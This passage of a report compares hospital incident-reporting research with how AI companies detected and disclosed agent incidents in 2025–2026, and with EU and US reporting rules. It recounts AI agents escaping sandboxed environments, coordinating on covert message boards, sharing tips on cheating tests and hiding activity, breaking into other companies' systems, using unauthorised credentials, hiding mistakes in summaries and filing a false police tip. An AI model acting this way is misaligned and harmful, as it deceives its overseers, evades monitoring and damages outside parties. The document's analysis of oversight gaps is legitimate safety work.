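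People who share a definition may still apply it differently. Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman (2022), in *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals*, sent seven short cases to hospitals in a safety network. Of the 82 that replied, 67 used the same classification scheme. Under that scheme, a serious safety event had to involve both a departure from accepted practice and significant harm.

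In one case, a critically ill newborn received three times the usual starting dose of a drug, which was still within the permitted range, and later had a cardiac arrest. About 53% of the hospitals saw a departure from accepted practice, 23% did not, and 24% were unsure. Of the 41 that saw a departure, 40 called the event serious. In another case, a pump failed while delivering a drug to a fragile heart patient, who recovered fully. Most hospitals saw a departure, but only 57% of those called the event serious, while 42% did not.

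Poppy and colleagues deliberately chose cases they had found hard to agree on, and the descriptions were brief, so everyday disagreement is probably smaller. The hospitals disagreed most where applying the scheme meant judging what good practice required or whether fairly mild harm was significant. An AI company could expect similar disagreement over "materially increased risk", even if every team used the same document.

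High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading when serious events are rare. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors reviewing prisoners' medical records agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that the doctors would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance, because nearly all their answers were "no". Two reviewers sorting mostly harmless AI transcripts could likewise agree on almost all of them but disagree on the few that are harmful.

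Training does not always solve this. The family doctors in *Patient safety incidents are common in primary care* had prepared with focus groups, video and online lessons, but experts decided that more than half of the 694 incidents the doctors reported did not meet the study's definition. Over-reporting is usually less harmful than not reporting, but it takes up reviewers' time.

People may also recognise an event and still not expect anyone to record it. Belayneh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in classification and reporting of restrictive practices*, surveyed 491 mental health workers in 41 countries about 44 scenarios involving restraint, seclusion and other forms of coercion. In one, staff locked a ward door to stop a patient leaving. Half the respondents said this was definitely a restrictive practice, and 38% said staff should definitely report it as one. Only about 29%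 thought their own facility would definitely record it.

In all 44 scenarios, what respondents thought staff should report differed by a statistically significant amount from what they expected their facility to report. It differed significantly from what they recognised in only 10. This suggests that local habits prevent more reports than personal doubts do, although the respondents were volunteers describing their workplaces and nobody checked the facilities' records.

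### Whether fear matters more than definitions

When asked directly why they do not report incidents, hospital staff tend to cite fear most often. Of the 211 cancer care staff surveyed in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 60.7% agreed that they did not want to get into trouble and 59.2% worried about legal action. Only 18% did not know who was responsible for reporting. The 308 Jordanian nurses in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* knew a good deal about incident reporting, but their main barriers were discipline, blame and forgetting.

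The surveys probably understate the effect of unclear definitions, because they mostly cover events that staff already regard as errors. A nurse who thinks an infection is a normal side effect will not say that fear stopped her from reporting it, because she doesn't think there was anything to report. The Inspector General's studies, by contrast, began with harm that physicians found in the records, including harm that staff had never thought of as an event. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that staff know what to report and that a better list would change little. The administrators' explanations probably understate the effect of fear.

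Some studies found both fear of punishment and uncertainty about what to report among the same nurses. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes a survey of 251 critical care nurses in Iran, whose barriers to reporting included blame, financial penalties and the lack of a clear description of an error. It also includes a Jordanian survey in which about half of 229 nurses thought that a medication error had to be "serious" before anyone needed to report it. A nurse who fears punishment can then avoid reporting an error by calling it minor.

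Senior colleagues' behaviour also seems to matter. In *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, more than three-quarters of trainee doctors had experienced a safety incident in the past year, but fewer than half had filed a report. Those who had not filed one were less familiar with the reporting system and had not seen senior doctors use it. A written definition would help with unfamiliarity, but it would not make up for senior staff who never report.

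Based on the 2012 hospital figures, the share of events captured would have risen from 14% to 38% if staff had reported every event of the types they commonly reported. The administrators suspected that staff failed to report these events because they lacked time and believed somebody else would do it, though fear could have contributed too. Capturing most of the remaining 62% would have required staff to see more kinds of event as reportable. If the administrators were even close to right, this rough comparison suggests that more events went unreported because staff didn't recognize them as reportable than because staff were reluctant to report them.

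Some evidence suggests that people can get better at recognizing reportable incidents even when the penalties stay the same. In a controlled study, *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, trainee doctors took a course and then judged more of the incidents in written cases to be worth reporting. The change persisted at follow-up, while the control group showed no lasting change. But these were only opinions about written cases, and doctors may be less willing to report real incidents on a ward.

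However, hospitals have not always reported captured events to outsiders, even when the law clearly required it. A companion memo, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined the 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported 5.

Confusion about the criteria probably explains part of this. Staff at one hospital did not report an infection because they thought the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals could not confirm whether they had reported an event, and the office counted those cases as unreported. The sample is tiny, but an earlier study by the same office found an even lower reporting rate. In that study, hospitals reported 3 of the 35 events that rules required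 them to report.

Falls are the clearest evidence that definitions alone are not enough. Hospital staff reported every fall in the 2012 sample, partly because everyone knew that falls counted. Yet a September 2025 report listed on the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries. It is hard to believe that so many nursing homes didn't know such a fall was a serious event.

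## What the AI cases of 2025 and 2026 show

AI companies have published nothing like the patient records that let researchers count unreported harm in hospitals. The evidence about how their staff handled warnings comes from company reports, journalists' sources and letters from members of Congress. This evidence is enough to date the main steps in several incidents, and it sometimes shows whether the delay occurred before anyone noticed the event, while the news was being passed up to the company's leaders, or after they knew.

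### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face has the fullest public record. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces it back to May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Most of these dates come from that report:

- **26 May:** By this date, agents had reached the internet from an environment that should have blocked it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
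- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, who were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Artifactory had crashed the night before, and a second alert led responders to signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline.
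- **6 July:** OpenAI told JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, about the security flaw.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network.
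- **20 July:** OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and told the company.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) published its first account.

Detection failed in the eight days between 11 and 19 July. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the compromise through its own monitoring and reported the attack to law enforcement. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

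The weeks before the break-in, by contrast, provide the clearest public example of warning signs about AI that staff saw but leaders did not hear about. One team saw the message board a month before on-call staff identified it on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence, and the significance of what the agents were doing with it, were still "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response.

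The on-call staff may have had a good reason for letting the test run. The test measured whether agents could find and exploit security flaws, so an agent probing the network could appear to be carrying out its assigned task. A rule that made any internet connection from a sealed environment reportable would have removed that ambiguity and required a report on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began.

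OpenAI's handling of the flaw in Artifactory supports this reading. Security staff recognize an administrator-level compromise, and the software industry has a settled practice of telling developers about flaws in their products. OpenAI took the service offline the same day and told JFrog, Artifactory's developer, the next day. There was no established category for a message board run by agents, and weeks passed without escalation. The comparison is imperfect, since the July compromise was more serious and a crash had already prompted people to investigate.

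It is less certain that an earlier report would have prevented the breach. Leaders who heard about the internet access in May might also have let the tests continue. In July, after a compromise had been confirmed, responders fixed the faults they knew about and the tests resumed within two days. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair, because outsiders do not know how many similar signals its staff looked into that summer and rightly dismissed.

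The delay did cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, agents used another flaw to get into OpenAI's own systems. They eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

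None of the agents alerted a human either. A letter from US Representative Greg Casar to OpenAI (2026) summarises the outside investigators' finding that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board and some 700 joined the attack. In aviation, every additional witness makes a report more likely, but additional agents evidently do not have this effect when they share the same habits.

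### The German wiki

While one set of agents was using Artifactory, others were leaving messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. They swapped tips on cheating in tests and on hiding what they were doing. The story broke in Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report based on work by outside researchers and on unnamed sources. The dates up to 22 June in this table come from SiliconANGLE:

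| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit |
| June | A moderator starts deleting their pages, and the agents create backups |
| 21 June | Someone on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco views the site, browsing as a person would |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to questions from Congress without describing the episode |
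| 4 September | Reuters and the researchers publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the "wiki incident" |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has received a report from OpenAI, but not when |

The visit on 21 June is the earliest public sign that anyone at OpenAI knew. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites the researchers' suggestion that the company was aware of the wiki by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. The timing fits, since the edits stopped a day after the first visit, but the evidence is circumstantial. An engineer could have followed a link from a log without realizing how many pages there were. Accounts also differ on how long the activity lasted. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, puts it at roughly two months rather than one.

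Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learnt of the episode "weeks" before September, which sounds more like late July or August than June. If the sources and the network records are both right, the news may have taken a month or more to get from whoever visited the site to the officials, which would be a failure of escalation. It is equally possible that senior people knew in June and the sources were speaking loosely, in which case the whole delay was a failure of disclosure.

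The evidence for reluctance is stronger for the later weeks. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to examine this kind of activity more widely and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Nolan, drawing on the Reuters story, goes further and says that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. Reuters reported only that officials "kept it under wraps", which is the safer claim.

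On 10 August, Congressman Casar had also asked OpenAI, in a list of questions, how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or test environments. According to his follow-up letter, OpenAI's reply of 31 August acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe or count them. A company may reasonably be unsure whether an odd event belongs in a public report, but it has much less reason to be unsure when someone has asked about that type of event.

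The lack of a standard also does not explain why OpenAI did not contact the people whose site its agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman spoke to Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, for *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. He said on 9 September that the company had still not contacted him, though the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

The same article reported more than ten further sites. One researcher counted 18 and another group 23, but Reuters could not verify every claim. Much of this activity was closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI told Reuters that its own, wider review had so far found nothing "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That is a very high threshold, and many events that its staff ought to have reported internally would fall below it.

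The researchers found the wiki without inside access. Willison quotes them as saying that they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and then searched those. OpenAI had better evidence, so detection was probably not the obstacle once anyone there chose to look.

### OpenAI's statement on the missing standard

OpenAI's explanation of 5 September depends on a distinction between misalignment incidents and what it called the "misalignment properties of our models". A system card can report that a model tends to use the internet in unintended ways without reporting that it did so on a particular person's website on a particular day. In the statement, which Engadget printed, OpenAI said the missing "clear standard for how to report misalignment" would also have to cover examples that do not look like traditional security incidents. The company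 pointed to three earlier publications that had described early signs of behaviour like that on the wiki.

This resembles NASA's treatment of foam strikes as "in-family". Once a company has described a type of behaviour and moved on, the next example looks like more of the same, even if it is larger in scale or affects an outsider for the first time.

Six reports that OpenAI published on 16 September, along with its new disclosure framework, give some support to the claim that it had no working process. None involved a breach on the scale of Hugging Face, and several look like things a company would have little reason to hide. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered them:

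- On 9 August, staff found an unreleased model inserting unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work. They identified 27 affected summaries.
- On 9 July, they found models in the GPT-5.6 series writing summaries that hid mistakes from users.
- On 25 May, they found that a model had used somebody's exposed access key without permission while looking up earnings figures, and had then invented the figures.
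- On the same day, they found that a model answering a question about lakes had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.

The gap between discovery and publication therefore ranged from 38 to 114 days. For the wiki, 75 days passed between the first known visit and the Reuters story, near the middle of that range. OpenAI was slow to disclose incidents of this kind in general, not only the embarrassing one. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company called its past disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited until it could combine several examples. But OpenAI published all six incidents after the wiki story broke, so we can't tell when, or whether, it would have published them otherwise.

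Judging by the order in which ITPro lists the six reports, a fifth, also with a discovery date in May, appears to concern agents that used a software repository as a message board. If this was the Artifactory board, someone at OpenAI had recorded it as a misalignment finding about six weeks before the leaders of incident response turned out not to know about it. That would fit OpenAI's account that it handles misalignment and security through separate processes, though the link between the report and the Artifactory board is based on two press summaries.

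The missing standard explains less about events that were plainly security incidents, because OpenAI already had a procedure for those. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed the next day, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. That weakens the disclosure as evidence of openness, since OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret for long.

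### Events found weeks or months later

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description, which it had made up. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator saw it.

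Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September and stopped the automated test. It told the police on 7 October, met them on 8 October and published a report on 9 October. It also notified the White House. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police department calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

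Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the call to the police, and nobody at Anthropic knew for the first 72. A list of reportable events could not have shortened those 72 days, because there was nobody to apply it. The other nine days are harder to excuse. In European aviation, a captain and an airline that each took their full 72 hours to report would still have told the authority within six days.

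Anthropic's instructions also left room for doubt about what the model had done wrong. They prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. A reviewer might have hesitated over whether the model had disobeyed, but not over whether it had sent false information to a public authority.

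The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests followed much the same course. The company found them only when it searched its old transcripts, and it published the first three within days.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an even longer lapse, apparently the eleven-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August. Bioweapon filters were missing on platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. In February, while the filters were still missing, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low. The company had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and it has since revised the rating to low. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. An outside tip in April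 2026 had exposed a separate failure on the same platforms.

Late detection explains only part of the reporting delay in OpenAI's Medicare case. Its agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, the company learned of this in August, and it told the government on 10 September. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Detection was the larger problem, but it does not take weeks to recognise that access to a government health portal is important. By the time OpenAI replied to Congress on 31 August, it had learned of this case too.

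A breach during a May 2026 test of Google's Gemini model was not confirmed until September. Google may have noticed the breach late, or noticed it at once and kept quiet. The dates fit both explanations equally well, so the case is not evidence for either. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

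### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The Tumbler Ridge case is the one prominent case that began with a misuse signal, and the warning reached OpenAI's leaders. The company's automated tools and human investigators identified the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that they flagged it for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees then debated what to do, and some urged leaders to warn the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge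 mass murder case*. Management decided not to.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. It publicly confirmed the account's history on 20 February, ten days after the killings and more than seven months after the ban.

Unlike the engineers who found the message board, these employees had a written threshold. OpenAI would refer a user to the police if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that this activity did not. The company said it kept the threshold high because unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family, and because referrals intrude on users' privacy. Both concerns are legitimate, since most people who write about violence never commit any.

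News outlets reported the wording of the test differently, and the choice between "and" and "or" could decide whether a case like this reaches the police. CityNews reported that the risk had to be both imminent and credible, which would exclude a serious plan for an attack some months away. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) adds "planning" as an alternative to risk. UNN, citing the BBC, reported the test as a plausible *or* imminent plan, so a believable plan would be enough even without a date. Some of these reports are paraphrases, so they do not establish which test the managers applied.

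OpenAI later promised changes in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* lists them:

- better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the highest-risk offenders;
- stronger protocols for contacting the police;
- a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement.

The first promise addressed a separate detection failure. The attacker had opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only when the RCMP released the attacker's name. In Castanet's account, the second promise still concerned conversations that "cross the line into an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI was offering to act more reliably on cases that met that threshold, but its letter did not clearly change the threshold.

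A list with a lower threshold would have sent this case to the police in June 2025, for instance by requiring a referral whenever the company banned an account for furthering violence. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but they might have been able to combine the referral with other traces, such as the attacker's posts about mass shooters elsewhere online. The same rule would also have sent them the accounts of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI had a definition, but its threshold was too high to cover this case. The case therefore does little to support the claim that AI companies lack definitions, though it is good evidence that having one is not enough.

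### Comparing the delays

The table divides each delay at the point when staff are first known to have noticed the event. If somebody noticed it earlier and said nothing, the first interval is too long and the second too short.

| Case | From event to first known notice | From notice to telling anyone outside | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board before the Hugging Face breach | About 2 weeks | 55 days | Escalation |
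| Hugging Face break-in | 8 days | 1 day | Detection |
| German wiki | 28 days | Up to 76 days; the date of the report to the EU is unknown | Disclosure, perhaps after slow escalation |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | Detection, then disclosure |
| File uploaded as a citation | About 7 months | 114 days | Detection, then disclosure |
| Anthropic's April break-ins | About 3 months | 8 days at most | Detection |
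| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | Detection |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Unknown | More than 7 months | Disclosure, under a high threshold |

The seven-month figure for the uploaded file is based on the assumption that this is the same case The Indian Express dates to October 2025. The similar descriptions suggest that it is.

Companies told outsiders within nine days about two sets of break-ins and a false statement to the police, which were all obviously serious. They took much longer to report incidents involving a message board, an uploaded file and a defaced wiki, which fit no familiar category. We would expect this difference if missing definitions caused much of the delay. The Medicare case is an exception, because OpenAI took at least 10 days, and perhaps as many as 40, to tell the government about an event that was also obviously serious.

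Reluctance to report could produce a similar pattern. Victims of a break-in may find out on their own, as Hugging Face did, and a company gains little by hiding what is about to become public. The Philadelphia case counts against this explanation, because the tip was unread in a spam folder and Anthropic told the police anyway. By then, however, Anthropic had seen OpenAI criticized for a month over its silence about the wiki. At Babcock & Wilcox, too, a manager became more willing to report the same facts after Three Mile Island.

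### What a written list would have changed

The message board incident is the case where a defined reportable event seems most likely to have helped. If OpenAI had required staff to report every internet connection from a sealed environment to one named person, that person could have received the observation from late May, the alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July. Although each had an innocent explanation on its own, together they showed that agents had found a way out, were sharing it and kept returning to the same service.

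With a list of reportable events, the smaller cases that OpenAI published in September would probably also have been escalated sooner. Entries such as "An agent used a credential that nobody gave it" and "an agent uploaded a file to a public site" are easy to write, and the engineer who found either event would not have needed to decide whether it was important. A list might also have brought the wiki to senior officials' attention in June, if they did not already know about it, but it would have had less effect on what they did next. People who leave a direct question from Congress largely unanswered can also find reasons why an event does not match an entry, though they would have to defend those reasons to anyone who later read the log.

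A duty on staff to report would not have helped with the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, the false tip, the missing filters or the first weeks of the Medicare case, because no staff had seen these events. A list of reportable events could have helped in these cases only indirectly, by giving monitoring teams a description of what to search for. The Tumbler Ridge account needed a different threshold rather than a new entry on the list.

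In the known cases, undetected events outnumber events that staff saw and did not pass on, but this count is a poor guide to how common each failure is. AI companies do not publish most of their internal records, so few of these cases could show a warning that stopped at team level, even if most warnings stop there. Someone searching old transcripts can find an event that staff overlooked, and a journalist can learn of one that leaders concealed. But a ticket that a team lead closed as a misconfigured test usually leaves no trace outside the company.

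METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reviewed the Hugging Face breach, but their review did not fill this gap. According to Casar, they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the review did not cover the team that saw the message board in May. TechSpot reports that it did not cover OpenAI's own response either. Casar had also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. He was still waiting for an answer on 2 September.

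The 27 June decision to let the test run became public only because agents went on to attack another company, which announced the attack. If the agents had stopped at the message board, the alert would probably have remained a closed item in an on-call log.

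## Which AI events current laws and guidance make reportable

When OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, they probably had no legal duty to report it. The binding definitions in the European Union and California mostly apply only after someone has been hurt or something has been badly damaged. In October 2026, US federal agencies published a definition that probably would have covered the message board, but companies don't have to follow it.

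### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

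Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. They can send an incomplete report first. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

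Article 55 matters more for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

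Article 55 gives no number of days. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, does:

| Outcome | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
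| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity entry is the most useful for an AI company's staff, because they can recognise a break-in more easily than a breach of fundamental rights law. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition, so a company could argue that a break-in with no serious consequences is not a serious incident.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition somewhat. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 includes cases where an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, but only if the patient is harmed.

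It is also unclear how far the Act covers models in testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A lawyer could argue that the prototype was exempt, or that the exemption did not apply because an attack on another company's servers took place in real-world conditions, whatever the testers had planned.

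### Critical safety incidents in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
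2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second and fourth entries depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold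 at 100 deaths, according to a July 2025 analysis from the California Assembly.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline is of limited help with early warnings because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four entries in the definition of that term require harm to have already happened.

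The report must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and why it qualifies. Someone at the company therefore has to classify the event before reporting it, unlike a pilot who has rejected a take-off. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, although it does not have to review what they send. The researchers who found the German wiki could have used this channel.

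SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, an online legal database, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

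Warnings that do not meet the definition can reach the state by two other routes. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for taking such a concern to the attorney general or a federal authority. Neither route is designed for an engineer who has one strange transcript, because the first carries summaries of the company's own assessments and the second requires her to believe that the company's activities already pose a serious danger.

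### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had not triggered the law either.

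The likely reason is the phrase "death or bodily injury" in the third entry, though this is an inference from the statute and officials have not published this explanation. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for a time, which an ordinary reader would expect the entry to cover, but nobody was physically hurt. The second entry does not apply either, because the damage was far below $1 billion.

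The fourth entry is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require harm. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to cover their tracks. If they were hiding from OpenAI, they arguably deceived their developer to subvert its monitoring. The exemption for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The remaining question is whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. One could reasonably argue that it did, since hundreds of agents broke into another company. Officials evidently disagreed, or did not think the agents' conduct amounted to deception.

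State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. Developers would still have had to judge the risk, but the bill would not have automatically excluded an attack that injured no one.

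OpenAI had no duty to report the breach under SB 53, but California still sued the company over it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also alleged a public nuisance and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The suit could lead to penalties for poor safeguards after an attack, but it doesn't define in advance which events staff should report.

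### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 resembled SB 1047, and its list of incidents also included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators brought the act close to SB 53, so its incident definition probably excludes most of the events that SB 53 excludes.

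New York's deadline is shorter than California's. When Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, she said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The reports go to the state, which is setting up an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. As with the NRC's 2024 guidance on serious conditions at nuclear plants, a slow internal evaluation could delay the start of the 72 hours.

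Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the law's main distinction is being the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, traces both the New York and Illinois frameworks to SB 53.

### Control incidents in federal guidance

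On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They state that the practices are not legal guidance.

Older federal definitions mostly treat a computer system as the target of an incident. For an earlier exercise on AI incidents, CISA used a definition, quoted by SecurityWeek, that covers events that "actually or imminently jeopardize" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems and data connected with it. According to Nelson's (2026) slides for a NIST workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, AI fits the working definition as the victim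 or target of an attack, but it can also play other roles, such as helping an attacker deceive people.

The new guidance starts with the agent's own actions. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The agencies' full terms begin with "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.)

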